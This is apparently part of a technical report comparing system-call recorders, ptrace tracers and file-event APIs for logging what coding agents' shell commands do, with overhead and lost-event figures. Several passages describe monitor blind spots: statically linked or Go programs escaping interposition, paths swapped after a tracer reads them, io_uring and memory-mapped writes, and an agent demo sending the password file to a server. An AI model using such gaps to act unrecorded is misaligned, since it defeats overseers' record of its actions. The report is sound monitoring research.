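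A command as demanding as Postmark could easily time out under auditd, because 16 seconds of work would take 128 seconds and the default timeout in Fan and colleagues' harness is 120 seconds. Auditd would also fill the disk quickly, since three minutes of Postmark produced 26 GB of logs with it, compared with 9 GB with sysdig and 41 GB with CamFlow.

### Up to twelve busy cores

The researchers then moved to a 12-core machine with 16 GB of memory and added five workloads: listing every file name in `/usr`, archiving `/usr/lib` with `tar`, loading a web server, reading and writing in a tight loop, and compiling the Linux kernel. They ran several copies of a workload at once to keep more cores busy.

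eAudit lost nothing on any workload, even when the read-write loop made about 17 million system calls a second. Sysdig lost most events on nearly all the multi-core workloads, and more than 95% in the worst case. Its processing speed is enough to explain losses of this size. Sekar and colleagues measured it at about a million records a second, so at 17 million calls a second it could keep only about 6%.

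Tracee and Tetragon, two security tools that use eBPF, dropped about 90% of events on Postmark, compared with about 60% for sysdig. The test may be unfair to them, since their developers may never have meant them to log every system call all the time. The researchers had to write their own logging rules for Tetragon, and they found no way to record the arguments a program was started with. They repeated the Postmark test with an example configuration that comes with Tetragon and got essentially the same losses.

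This table gives recorder CPU overhead without added sleeps.

| Recorder | Postmark | shbm |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| CamFlow | 50% | 39% |
| sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| auditd | 900% | 118% |

For tools that lost events, these figures are too low, because a recorder spends less time on an event it drops. Users of eAudit would also notice a slowdown greater than its 4% or 5%. Across all workloads and core counts, its overhead averaged 3.1% in CPU time but about 18% in wall-clock time. Part of the difference is probably time that eAudit's hooks spend inside the workload's own system calls. Without the three workloads that do little except make system calls (`find`, `tar` and the read-write loop), the wall-clock average fell to 5.8%.

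A later test on a larger machine found that eAudit also lost a small share of events. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) reran the seven workloads with 16 threads on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores. They also tested Nitro, a competing eBPF recorder they had built, and QuickLog2. Nitro adds cryptographic tags to its log so that an investigator can detect later changes, and QuickLog2 adds such tags to auditd. The table shows the share of events each tool lost, averaged over 30 runs.

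| Workload | eAudit | Nitro | QuickLog2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark | 1.9% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| shbm | 0.2% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| `tar` | 2.4% | 1.5% | 96.4% |
| `find` | 2.7% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| Web server | 0.9% | 0.5% | 95.2% |
| Read-write loop | 4.9% | 2.2% | 98.0% |
| Kernel compile | 0% | 0% | 30.9% |

Sekar and colleagues had tested eAudit on up to 12 cores and warned that larger processors might need several ring buffers or more than one logging thread. Even so, eAudit's worst loss here was 4.9%, on a workload designed only to make as many system calls as possible.

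### Compiling the Linux kernel

The kernel compile is the most useful of these workloads for judging a tool that records a coding agent's commands, because it is a real build that starts many processes and opens many files.

Sysdig recorded nearly all of the build's events in Sekar and colleagues' test, whereas Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share. In Zhao and colleagues' test, eAudit lost nothing and QuickLog2 lost 31%. A recorder that fails badly on Postmark can therefore be good enough for a build, but not every tool handles a build well.

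The number of calls helps explain sysdig's result. One compile made about 27 million of the system calls that eAudit logs. If the compile took a minute, the average would be 450,000 calls a second, less than half of what sysdig can process, though short bursts could exceed that limit.

For one kernel compile, eAudit wrote 605 MB of logs and sysdig wrote 5.03 GB. Gzip reduced these to 178 MB and 619 MB. Few agent sessions compile a whole kernel, but agents often repeat the same build or test command many times, so a harness that keeps complete logs would need to compress or delete old ones.

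### Complete tools at their default settings

Houssel and colleagues, who had measured the overhead of single eBPF hooks, also tested complete tools in August 2026. They reused their three workloads of 50,000 operations each and ran each tool with its default settings in its own Fedora 35 virtual machine. For each workload, they compared the number of events of one kind that the tool recorded with the known true number, such as 50,000 process creations.

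| Tool | Source of events | Increase in CPU time | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | eBPF tracepoints | 5.9% (network), 12% (files) | None |
| SPADE | auditd | 13.4% (processes) | 91–99% |
| CamFlow | Security hooks in a patched kernel | 55% (network), 45% (files) | About 95% (network), 96% (files), none (processes) |

ConProv, which monitors only nine points in the kernel, missed more than 97% of events, and ProvBPF was among the tools that lost 90% to 100% in most workloads. The researchers also reported large logs and considerable losses for general-purpose tracing tools, a group that includes sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon.

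This is independent support for eAudit, since Houssel and colleagues didn't develop it. They attribute its result partly to the fact that it writes a plain stream of events, while SPADE, CamFlow, ConProv and ProvBPF turn events into a graph of processes and files. eAudit wrote 4.1 million entries for 50,000 runs of `echo`, about 82 per run. Its result suggests that a harness should save the raw events while a command runs and interpret them afterwards.

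The results also suggest that recording many kinds of event need not add much more overhead than recording one. In the same researchers' tests of single hooks, a tracepoint program that recorded only file creations added 8.63% to the processor time of the file workload. eAudit, which tracked about 80 system calls, added 12%. The gap was larger on the network workload, where the figures were 1.43% and 5.9%. The comparison is rough because the single-hook tests ran on a different operating system.

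### Two opposite results for auditd

Auditd lost no events in Sekar and colleagues' test, but SPADE, which gets its events from auditd, lost at least 91% in Houssel and colleagues' test. Neither group investigated the difference, so the explanations below are inferences from how the two tests worked.

The two studies used different software to read the log. Sekar and colleagues had auditd write to an ordinary file and counted the entries there, while Houssel and colleagues counted the events that SPADE output. If SPADE couldn't process events as fast as auditd supplied them, it may have dropped events that auditd had already received. In that case, the kernel's audit queue would have worked properly, and a larger queue wouldn't have helped.

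The settings also differed. Sekar and colleagues tried every setting that might affect performance and kept the best ones, while Houssel and colleagues used the defaults. But with the kernel's default wait of 60 seconds, an overloaded auditd should mainly have slowed the workload rather than lost events. Default settings can explain the loss only if Fedora or SPADE had shortened the wait, or if events were lost after leaving the queue.

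Another possibility is that some of the "lost" events were ones that SPADE never tried to record. Sekar and colleagues chose the system calls and then looked for them in the log, whereas Houssel and colleagues looked for one chosen event in whatever each tool records by default. If a tool's rules leave out that event, or if the tool merges repeated events into one, the calculation counts the missing entries as loss, though in this report's terms they would be a gap in coverage.

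The overhead figures are easier to reconcile. Auditd's slowdown of five to eight times is in wall-clock time, whereas the 13.4% that Houssel and colleagues reported for SPADE is processor time, which waiting barely increases. SPADE could therefore have made the workload take much longer without raising that figure much.

Jiang and colleagues' test of auditd and the test of QuickLog2 also showed heavy losses. The QuickLog2 result doesn't measure auditd alone, because QuickLog2 changes auditd's kernel code. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of QuickLog2's loss to its signing step, which holds records in the kernel and keeps auditd from passing them on.

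An experiment could settle most of this by running SPADE on a workload with 50,000 process creations and counting them in both auditd's own log and SPADE's output. If all 50,000 were in the log, SPADE would be the cause of the lost events. Until then, the safest reading is that auditd can keep a complete log if its queue is set to wait, but that this greatly slows commands that make many system calls.

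### Why CamFlow looked inexpensive

In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), CamFlow's developers, Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, reported that it lengthened a kernel compile from 433 to 442 seconds (2%) and a Postmark run from 71 to 79 seconds (11%). They gave no figure for lost events in either test.

Sekar and colleagues measured roughly the same wall-clock overhead when they ran Postmark at full speed, but CamFlow was losing most of the events they counted. When they slowed the workload until CamFlow lost less than 10% of them, its logging process used 3.6 times as much processor time as Postmark. The full-speed overhead was low partly because CamFlow hadn't done all the logging work.

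A simple model shows how little an overhead figure says when the loss is high. Suppose every event costs some time in the hook, and each event that isn't dropped costs more time to deliver and store. Let *h* be the overhead from the hooks, *d* the overhead that delivery would cause if the recorder dropped nothing, and *L* the event loss. The measured overhead is then

*o* = *h* + (1 − *L*)*d*

The overhead of a complete log would be *h* + *d*, where *h* is the overhead of the hooks and *d* is the overhead of delivering every event. This total is between *o*, if the hooks cause all of the measured overhead *o*, and *o*/(1 − *L*), if delivery causes all of it and *L* is the fraction of events lost.

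For CamFlow on Houssel and colleagues' file workload, *o* was 45% and *L* was 96%, so the overhead of a complete log could have been anywhere from 45% to 1,125%. For SPADE on the process workload, the range is 13.4% to 149% even with the lowest reported loss, 91%. eAudit lost no events, so its 12% overhead on the file workload is that of a complete log. The model relies on each delivered event adding the same overhead, which is unlikely to be exactly true on an overloaded machine, but the ranges are too wide for this to matter much.

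CamFlow's loss also varied between tests. It recorded all 50,000 process creations in Houssel and colleagues' test, but Sekar and colleagues had to slow a similar workload about eightfold before CamFlow recorded every program start. The two tests used different machines and counted different events, so a loss figure from one computer may not apply to another.

A paper may report both overhead and completeness but measure them on different workloads. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adapts eAudit's design to Android phones. It reports an overhead of at most 3.6% on Geekbench, a performance benchmark, but tests completeness on 100 popular apps, by comparing its recorder with ftrace, the Linux kernel's built-in tracer. The recorder captured 33% more system calls than ftrace, so ftrace missed at least a quarter of the calls. The comparison doesn't show how many calls both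 tools missed, or how much the recorder slowed the apps.

### How the number of processors changes the cost

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, measured auditd, sysdig and LTTng (a tracer that runs as a kernel module) on machines with 1 to 32 processors. Their tests show better than any others how much a recorder's overhead depends on spare processors, but the figures themselves are now mainly of historical interest. Sysdig, for example, has changed since then. Sekar and colleagues chose its kernel module in 2024 because the eBPF version was slower, while Houssel and colleagues described it in 2026 as an eBPF tool.

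The table gives the increase in time per request or operation on physical machines. Nginx is a web server.

| Workload | Recorder | 1 processor | 4 processors | 16 processors | 32 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | auditd | 597% | 101% | 35% | 35% |
| Nginx | sysdig | 70% | 26% | 15% | 16% |
| Nginx | LTTng | 25% | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| Postmark | auditd | 406% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| Postmark | sysdig | 89% | 19% | 18% | 22% |
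| Postmark | LTTng | 10% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| 7-Zip | auditd | 17% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| 7-Zip | sysdig | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 7-Zip | LTTng | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Each recorder processes its events in a single thread, so most of the slowdown disappears once that thread has a processor to itself. Adding more processors helps less. The largest slowdown was for auditd with Nginx on a single-processor virtual machine, where the time per request rose by 821%. The same recorder may therefore slow an agent much more in a small cloud sandbox than on a developer's workstation.

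The overhead would probably be higher in real use, because Dong and colleagues had the recorders write to memory instead of a disk. They also did not report how many events were lost in these tests. On Postmark, auditd added about 80% overhead on machines with four or more processors, far less than the eightfold slowdown that Sekar and colleagues saw on two cores. The difference could come from spare processors and faster storage, but also from dropped events or a shorter list of logged calls.

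The same researchers asked security engineers how much overhead they would accept from a monitoring tool. The most common answer in the 37 valid questionnaires was less than 3%. Auditd's average overhead was below 3% for only two of the seven applications they tested, a Python web framework and an encryption benchmark.

### Claude Code with a recorder running

Stress tests show where recorders fail, but an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Two groups have measured recorders during actual agent tasks. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an eBPF recorder that follows the agent's process tree. It also attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's messages to and from the model, so it can read them and link each action to the model's response. The researchers had Claude Code explore a repository, write a script and compile a project. Averaged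 over three runs, the recorder lengthened these tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% respectively.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with AgentSight and a new recorder, also called AgentLoupe. The new recorder labels each process, file and network socket with the model interaction that led to it. If the agent writes a script and the system's scheduler runs it an hour later, the new process inherits the label from the file. AgentSight can't make that link, because the scheduler isn't in the agent's process tree.

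The tests used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 on a four-core machine. Each time in the table is the average of five runs.

| Task | No recorder | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label tracking | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s (+4.5%) | 169.97 s (+1.7%) | 174.65 s (+4.5%) |
| Write and check a script | 100.40 s | 102.90 s (+2.5%) | 103.49 s (+3.1%) | 108.40 s (+8.0%) |
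| Compile a program | 23.00 s | 23.40 s (+1.7%) | 22.97 s (−0.1%) | 24.78 s (+7.7%) |

The compile row is the most informative because that task involves few exchanges with the model. AgentSight added 0.4 seconds and AgentLoupe 1.8 seconds. Without label tracking, AgentLoupe appeared to make the task slightly faster. Recording can't speed up a compiler, so this must be random variation, and AgentSight's 0.4 seconds could be as well. Bao and colleagues didn't report how much the five runs varied. They point out that in the two longer tasks, changes in network delay and in the number of model responses can outweigh the recorder's effect.

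These overheads are also for whole tasks, so the commands themselves may have slowed down more. For example, if the compiler accounted for 80% of the 23 seconds and AgentLoupe slowed nothing else, it slowed the compiler by about 9.6%.

Neither group reported event loss. AgentSight filters events in the kernel to reduce the risk of loss, but its developers didn't check the number of recorded events against a known count. The low overheads could therefore partly reflect missing events, as they did with CamFlow.

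The recorders also follow fewer operations than eAudit does. AgentSight's developers give opening files, starting programs and making connections as examples of the system calls it monitors. In one demonstration, it captured 521 events as an agent cloned and built a C project and sent the system's password file to a server. AgentLoupe also follows writes, but Bao and colleagues do not mention deletions or renames among the calls it captures. Deletions accounted for 39% of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents, so a recorder for everyday use would have to include them.

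### Package installs and test suites

None of these studies measured a large package installation. It would be a demanding test, since an installer such as npm downloads many archives, unpacks them into thousands of small files and may run scripts from the packages. In the closest test, Pasquier and colleagues unpacked the Linux kernel source code with CamFlow running. The time rose from 11.16 to 11.36 seconds, or 2%, but again they gave no figure for event loss. Postmark also creates many small files, but much more intensively than an installer that has to wait for downloads.

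The studies also leave out test suites with many parallel workers, although agents spend most of their shell time running tests. The kernel compile is a reasonable substitute for a suite that mainly computes, but a weaker one for a suite that starts a database, opens thousands of local connections and deletes its temporary files after each test.

A package installation would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could install the same packages from a local cache with and without the recorder and compare the times. Any new file without a matching event in the log would indicate a lost event or a gap in coverage. This check would miss temporary files, so the experimenter would also need a small program that creates and deletes a fixed number of files during the installation.

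## How ptrace stops each system call, and what that costs

ptrace is a system call that lets one process, the tracer, stop another and read its memory and its registers, where the processor keeps the values it is working on. One such tracer is strace, a standard Linux command that prints another program's system calls. A ptrace recorder doesn't drop events under load, because the recorded program waits while the recorder handles each one. The program has to wait at every system call, even on an idle machine, whereas auditd makes it wait only when auditd's queue is full.

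### One traced system call

Suppose the harness runs `strace -f touch notes.txt`. The file creation then goes as follows:

1. strace tells the kernel to let `touch` run until its next system call.
2. `touch` calls `openat`. The kernel stops the process before carrying out the call and wakes strace.
3. strace reads the call's number and arguments from the registers. The path argument is only an address, so strace copies the text from the memory of `touch`.
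4. strace resumes `touch`. The kernel creates the file, stops the process a second time and wakes strace again.
5. strace reads the result, which is a file descriptor or an error code, writes a line to its log and resumes `touch`.

Each thread can have only one stopped call at a time, so no queue can overflow. If the tracer falls behind, the threads stay stopped until it catches up. The log therefore contains every system call the traced processes make while the tracer is running.

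The two stops slow the traced program because they require four context switches, in which the processor switches from running one process to another (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017, *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability Extended Technical Report*). For a quick call, such as reading from a file that is already in memory, even one switch takes far longer than the call itself.

### Slowdown as call rate times added time

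Suppose a command takes *T* seconds without a tracer and makes *r* system calls per second, or *rT* in total. If tracing adds *c* seconds to each call, the traced command takes *T* + *rTc* seconds. Dividing by *T* gives

slowdown = 1 + *rc*

*zpoline* (Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured *c* of 31.2 microseconds for each call intercepted through ptrace on a server with Linux 5.15. At that value, a command that makes 3,200 calls a second takes 10% longer, and one that makes 32,000 takes twice as long.

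For a compile, two measurements from different studies give an estimate of *r*. Sekar and colleagues counted about 27 million system calls in one Linux kernel compile. Chaignon (2020), in *strace –seccomp-bpf*, timed a kernel build at 12 minutes 27 seconds without a tracer. Dividing the count by the time gives about 36,000 calls a second, so the predicted slowdown is 1 + 36,000 × 0.0000312 = 2.1. Chaignon's build took 24 minutes 54 seconds under strace, a slowdown of 2.0.

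Copying small files has a much higher call rate. O'Callahan and colleagues used `cp -a` to copy 15,200 files in 1.04 seconds, or about 14,600 files a second. They don't report the number of system calls, but each file needs at least about ten: two opens, two reads (the second finds the end of the file), a write, two closes, and three calls to copy the owner, permissions and times. That makes *r* about 146,000 and the predicted slowdown a factor of 5.6. In another test, on different files, strace slowed `cp` by a factor of 4.8.

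The agreement is partly luck, since the numbers come from different machines and the two kernel builds may have differed in size. Sekar and colleagues also counted only the 80 kinds of system call that their recorder logs, while strace stops at all of them. *c* isn't constant either, because copying a path out of another process takes longer than reading a number from a register, and in a parallel build all the processes have to wait for the same tracer. The formula is still accurate enough to distinguish a 10% slowdown from a fivefold one.

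### What tracing adds to builds, checkouts and copies

The `cp` figure comes from *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors* by Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024). They found 45 tools that record where a program's results came from, and got five of them, including strace, to run on all their benchmarks. They ran each benchmark three times on a single core of a laptop processor.

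Four of the five tools use ptrace. strace only logs system calls, while CARE and ReproZip also copy the files a program uses, so that someone else can rerun it. rr records enough to replay a run in a debugger. The fifth, fsatrace, replaces functions in the C library instead of stopping the program. The table gives wall-clock overhead.

| Workload | fsatrace | strace | CARE | rr | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
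| CPU benchmarks | 5% | 16% | 9% | 49% | 75% |
| Compiling with gcc | 4% | 206% | 136% | 321% | 344% |
| Unpacking archives | 4% | 114% | 44% | 195% | 149% |
| Checking out a repository | 5% | 160% | 71% | 177% | 428% |
| Postmark | 2% | 650% | 231% | 259% | 1,733% |
| `cp` | 37% | 380% | 641% | 232% | 5,791% |
| Geometric mean, all benchmarks | 0% | 66% | 45% | 146% | 193% |

A gcc compile that normally takes 40 seconds would take about 122 seconds under strace, just over the 120-second default limit in Fan and colleagues' harness. If strace slowed all of an agent's tool time that much, response time would more than double, based on the share of response time that Zhu and colleagues measured for tools.

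Grayson and colleagues doubt that overhead follows a linear formula like the one above, because grouping their benchmarks by call rate and overhead produced more distinct groups than a few linear relationships would. In other work, overhead still tends to rise with call rate. Navarro Leija et al. (2020), in *Reproducible Containers*, used ptrace to make programs give the same output on every run. The average overhead was 3.49× on software builds that read and write many files, and under 2% on a bioinformatics workflow that mainly computes. Part of that overhead comes from making the runs identical, which a tool that only records effects doesn't need to do.

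The absolute delay to short commands is smaller than these figures suggest. In *Status and Desiderata for Syscall Tracing and Virtualization Support*, Davoli and Berardi (2025) ran `cat` on a small file 1,000 times, which took 0.99 seconds without a tracer and 5.99 seconds with a simple ptrace program. That is a sixfold slowdown but adds only 5 milliseconds per command. No user would notice that, but they would notice the delay to builds, test suites and package installations.

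### Stopping only at chosen calls

By default, strace stops the program at every system call and then discards the calls the user didn't select, so showing only network connections doesn't avoid the delay from all the other calls. Chaignon's kernel build took twice as long even though strace was printing only `connect` calls, which are rare in a build.

The `--seccomp-bpf` option, added in strace 5.3, moves the choice of which calls to stop into the kernel. seccomp, a Linux sandboxing feature, lets a process install a small filter program that the kernel runs before each system call. The filter's return value determines whether the kernel allows the call, refuses it or notifies a tracer. strace installs a filter that returns "notify the tracer" for the chosen calls and "allow" for the rest. It then lets the program run freely instead of requesting a stop at the next call. A chosen call still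 involves two stops, because the filter runs only at entry and strace has to request the stop at exit.

With this option, the kernel build ran about twice as fast as under plain strace, according to Chaignon's earlier blog post, *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019), which brings it close to its untraced time. Tracing to record effects would speed up less, because the tracer must still stop at the calls that open, delete and rename files and start processes, and a build makes many of these. In the slowdown formula, *r* becomes the rate of the chosen calls only. If a filter skips the reads, writes and closes in the `cp` example, five of the ten calls per file remain, and the predicted slowdown falls from 5.6 to 3.3.

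Skipping reads and writes loses little information, because the `openat` call already shows whether a program opened a file for reading or writing. Grayson and colleagues left individual reads and writes out of their strace logs for this reason. However, the filter can't skip calls by path, because it receives only the path's address and can't read the text. For example, it can't skip a compiler's searches for missing header files or opens in a cache directory.

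The filter can also break processes that outlive the tracer. Every child process inherits the filter, and no process can remove it. If the filter sends a call to a tracer that no longer exists, the call fails with an error that normally means the kernel doesn't support that call. For example, if an agent starts a development server in the background and the harness kills strace at the command's time limit, a surviving server may be unable to open another file. A harness that uses this option has to keep the tracer running until every process the command started has exited.

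### How rr avoided most stops

rr, a debugger that Mozilla's developers began, took a different approach to the same problem. It records a program's run so that a developer can replay it exactly, forwards or backwards, and for this it needs the result of every system call. A filter that skips common calls would leave holes in the recording, so O'Callahan and colleagues found a way to record those calls without stopping the program.

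rr loads a small library into each process it records. When the program reaches a system call instruction for the first time, ptrace stops it as usual, and rr tries to overwrite the instruction with a jump into the library. From then on, the library makes the call itself and writes the result to a buffer that it shares with rr. A seccomp filter lets calls through without a stop if they come from one particular instruction, which only the library uses. rr empties the buffer the next time the program stops for some other reason. Less common calls still go through ptrace.

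The table shows running times on a four-core laptop, as multiples of the time without rr. The `make` test built DynamoRIO with up to eight jobs at once.

| Workload | One core, without rr | rr, all calls through ptrace | rr with buffering | rr with buffering and block cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cp` | 0.98 | 24.53 | 3.68 | 1.49 |
| `make` | 3.36 | 11.32 | 7.84 | 7.85 |
| Firefox form tests | 1.07 | 4.66 | 1.50 | 1.49 |

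rr also has to save the data that a program reads. With block cloning, the file system stores a second reference to the same disk blocks, so rr doesn't have to copy them. A recorder of effects needs only the fact that a program read the file, so it would avoid that work altogether.

Buffering sped up the build much less than `cp`, for two reasons. The first is that rr runs only one thread at a time so that it can replay them in the same order, and confining `make` to one core already made it 3.36 times slower. A tool that only records effects doesn't need to do this. The second reason, which would also affect such a tool, is that the build started 2,430 processes, most of them brief. Each made at least 80 system calls before the buffering library had finished loading, so about 194,000 calls had to go through ptrace. An agent's test suites and package installations also start many short processes,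 so buffering would probably help them less than it helped `cp`.

These results date from 2017. O'Callahan and colleagues described the buffering code as a large maintenance burden. Other projects have since moved away from ptrace as well. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a faster alternative to the ptrace mode of gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts its programs' system calls. *Efficient Build Dependency Verification Using eBPF and Incremental Analysis* describes mkcheck2, which traces builds to find missing dependencies. The tool's developers chose eBPF because ptrace had made earlier tools of this kind slow.

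### Replacing library functions instead

Most programs make system calls through C library functions such as `open`. On Linux, the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` names a library to load before the others, and if that library has its own `open` function, the program uses it in place of the original. The replacement can log the path, call the real function and return its result. This technique, called library interposition, needs neither a tracer nor a context switch.

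Yasukata and colleagues measured 6 nanoseconds for a call intercepted in this way, about 1/5,000 of the time with ptrace. Writing a log entry takes additional time, but fsatrace, which writes one, added only 4% to gcc compile times. Its worst result was 37%, on `cp`.

Interposition misses some system calls. A statically linked program contains its own copy of the library functions, so Linux never loads the replacements. Go programs usually make system calls without the C library, and agents often run tools written in Go, such as Docker's command-line client and the JavaScript bundler esbuild. Even in an ordinary program, the GNU C library makes many system calls from internal functions that a preloaded library can't replace. O'Callahan and colleagues rejected interposition for rr because of direct system calls and differences between C libraries.

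An interposition recorder logs nothing when esbuild writes files, so its output is the same whether esbuild writes 50 files or none. fsatrace has another gap because it is designed to record file operations but not process starts.

The recorder also shares its memory with the program it records. *Secpoline* (Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues) shows that a hostile program can use this to influence or disable the recorder, and proposes hardware protection for the recorder's memory. For accidental damage by an agent, the programs that interposition misses are a bigger problem. Interposition would be a low-overhead way to collect hints about which files a build touched, but it can't show that a command didn't touch a file.

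### Commands that behave differently under ptrace

A thread can have only one tracer, so if the harness traces every command, an agent that runs a debugger or strace will get an error. Some software uses ptrace without the user knowing. O'Callahan and colleagues mention Firefox's crash reporting and Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, and rr has to emulate ptrace for them. LeakSanitizer, which checks C and C++ programs for memory leaks, also uses ptrace and reports a fatal error when another tracer is present. Recording alone could therefore make a test suite that uses LeakSanitizer fail.

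`sudo` fails for a different reason. It is a set-user-ID program, which means that it runs with the rights of the file's owner, in this case the administrator, whoever starts it. A tracer can change the memory of the program it traces, so an ordinary user who traced `sudo` could take over the machine. Linux prevents this by starting the program without the extra rights. An agent that needs `sudo apt install` would have to run it without tracing, unless the tracer itself has administrator rights. (Container settings and the Yama security module can forbid ptrace entirely.)

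Changes in timing can also break tests. If a test allows a server one second to start and the server normally takes 0.4 seconds, a threefold slowdown makes the test fail. Tracing changes the order in which threads run, so a bug that depends on that order may appear or disappear. An agent can't tell that the recorder caused the failure, and might spend several turns trying to fix code that works.

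The tracer must also follow child processes and threads, which strace does with `-f`. The kernel then attaches the tracer to each new process before it can run, so the trace has no gap at the start. The tracer stays attached even if the process's parent exits. This makes attribution more reliable than with eBPF, which can lose process-start events.

### Effects that leave no system call to stop

A program can map a file into its memory and change it with ordinary processor instructions. The kernel writes the changes to disk later, without a `write` call. Some linkers, which assemble compiled code into a finished program, create their output this way. The tracer records that the program opened the file and mapped it for writing, but not whether it changed anything, so it can report only a possible change. The tracer also misses operations submitted through io_uring, as do hooks on ordinary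 system calls.

Processes can also share memory with each other, so data can pass between them with no system call to record. For this reason, rr has to turn off memory sharing between the programs it records and the desktop's sound and display services. A shell command usually talks to a service through a socket, and a tracer can log the data written to it. Docker's client sends its requests as HTTP text, so a tracer can record the command's requests to Docker this way, but not which files the container then changes.

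A hostile program can also make the tracer record the wrong path for a call it stops, by changing the path after the tracer has read it. An ordinary build has no reason to do this, but a malicious package that an agent installs might. eBPF programs at system-call entry have the same weakness. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one address in the program's memory, and in 96 of those 282 the address points to a file name or file handle.

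## File-event APIs and their queue overflows

File-event APIs report file changes directly, whereas system-call recorders reconstruct them from paths and descriptors. A program names a directory, and the operating system sends the program an event when something there changes. Editors use these APIs to detect when Git has replaced an open file, and development servers use them to trigger rebuilds. Linux has two, inotify and fanotify. macOS has FSEvents, and Windows has ReadDirectoryChangesW and the NTFS change journal.

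The command normally keeps running while its events wait to be read, so a slow reader loses events instead of slowing the command, as with eBPF.

### What inotify delivers

An inotify reader adds a watch to each directory it follows and specifies which types of event to receive. Suppose it watches `/home/ana/project` and the agent runs `echo hello > notes.txt`. The kernel can queue four events: `IN_CREATE`, `IN_OPEN`, `IN_MODIFY` and `IN_CLOSE_WRITE`, the last of which means that a program closed a file it had opened for writing. Each event contains the number of the watch, the type of event and the file's name, according to Linux man-pages' *inotify(7)*. A rename produces two events with a shared number that links the old name to the new one. Events contain no process ID, time or file data.

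The kernel merges two successive identical events if the reader hasn't yet collected the first. A program that writes a log in a thousand pieces may produce a single `IN_MODIFY` event. Merging saves space in the queue, but the reader can't count writes from the events.

Three settings limit inotify. On a test server described in *I keep seeing MaxFilesWatch in an irregular fashion*, a post by a user of the build tool Pants, they allowed 16,384 queued events, 8,192 watches and 128 inotify instances (separate queues). A large JavaScript project can use up 8,192 watches because each subdirectory needs its own. JetBrains' *Inotify Watches Limit (Linux)* recommends raising the watch limit to about a million for its editors, which otherwise fall back to scanning the directory tree.

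When the queue is full, the kernel drops further events and adds a marker, `IN_Q_OVERFLOW`. The marker shows that events are missing, but not how many or from which directories.

The harness also needs to know when it has read every event a command caused. Because inotify delivers events in order, the harness can create a file in a watched directory after the command ends, then read until that file's event arrives.

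### A directory that fills before the watch exists

inotify can miss changes even when its queue is nearly empty. Suppose a build creates a directory called `dist`:

1. The build runs `mkdir dist`, and the kernel queues a creation event.
2. The build writes `dist/app.js` and `dist/tmp.js`, then deletes `dist/tmp.js`. Nothing watches `dist` yet, so the kernel queues no events for these files.
3. The reader collects the creation event and adds a watch to `dist`.
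4. The build writes `dist/app.css`, and the kernel reports it.
5. The reader lists the contents of `dist` and finds `app.js` and `app.css`.

The listing recovers `app.js`, but the record will never include `tmp.js`. No overflow marker appears, because the kernel never had an event to drop.

The reader must add the watch before it lists the directory, or it will miss any file created between the two steps. In this order, it may find `app.css` twice, which does no harm. If `dist` has subdirectories, the same race occurs at each level.

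A reader can miss the events for many files if a program creates them in a new directory before the reader adds a watch there. In O'Callahan and colleagues' test, `cp` copied about 14,600 files a second. At that rate, a reader that takes 5 milliseconds to add a watch would miss the events for about 73 files. If a program moves a full directory into the project, the reader gets an event for the directory but none for its contents.

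### What fanotify adds

fanotify, whose uses include virus scanning, can mark an entire file system instead of one directory at a time. The mark covers directories that don't exist yet, which removes the race. It also covers changes that arrive through another mount of the same file system, for example when a container has the project directory mounted inside it.

For a long time fanotify could not replace inotify. It gained events for creating, deleting and moving files only in Linux 5.1 (Linux man-pages, *fanotify(7)*), and an option to include file names in Linux 5.9 (Linux man-pages, *fanotify_init(2)*). With that option, an event also contains a handle for the file's directory, which a recorder can use to open the directory even if its path has changed. Since Linux 5.17, the event can also include a handle for the file itself, so a recorder can follow the file through several renames.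 A single `FAN_RENAME` event can contain both the old and the new name, whereas a recorder using inotify has to match two events that may arrive with others in between.

Events also contain the ID of the process responsible, but this doesn't always identify the command. Programs such as `touch` and `rm` finish within milliseconds, often before the reader collects the event. The reader then can't look up the process's parent, and Linux may have reused its ID for a new process. Since Linux 5.15, the reader can request that each event include a process file descriptor, which refers to one particular process. If that process has already exited, the reader gets an error instead of information about the wrong process. The harness still needs a separate log of process starts to link the event to the agent's shell.

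fanotify can merge consecutive events from the same process on the same file. A merged event might show that the process opened, modified and closed the file, but not in which order.

Before Linux 5.13, the queue held at most 16,384 events unless the reader requested an unlimited one. Administrators can now change the limit, and readers with administrator rights can still request an unlimited queue. Without those rights, a reader also can't mark a whole file system or see other processes' IDs. If the reader stalls, an unlimited queue takes up more and more kernel memory. A high but finite limit seems safer on a developer's machine, since the reader at least gets a marker when the queue overflows.

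Release 6.18 of the manual pages lists two recent additions to fanotify events. Linux 6.13 added error codes that show why the kernel couldn't open a file or process descriptor for an event. Linux 6.14 added events for mounting and unmounting file systems. A program can use these to detect a new file system mounted over a watched directory, whereas inotify reports neither the mount nor the later changes inside the new file system. A fanotify reader that also records file names needs a second queue for mount events, because the kernel doesn't allow both in the same queue.

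### FSEvents on macOS

On macOS, the kernel passes file changes to a daemon, which delivers them to readers in batches. The reader chooses the delay between batches, and Apple's *Using the File System Events API* uses three seconds in its example. One stream covers a directory and everything below it, so new subdirectories need no extra watches.

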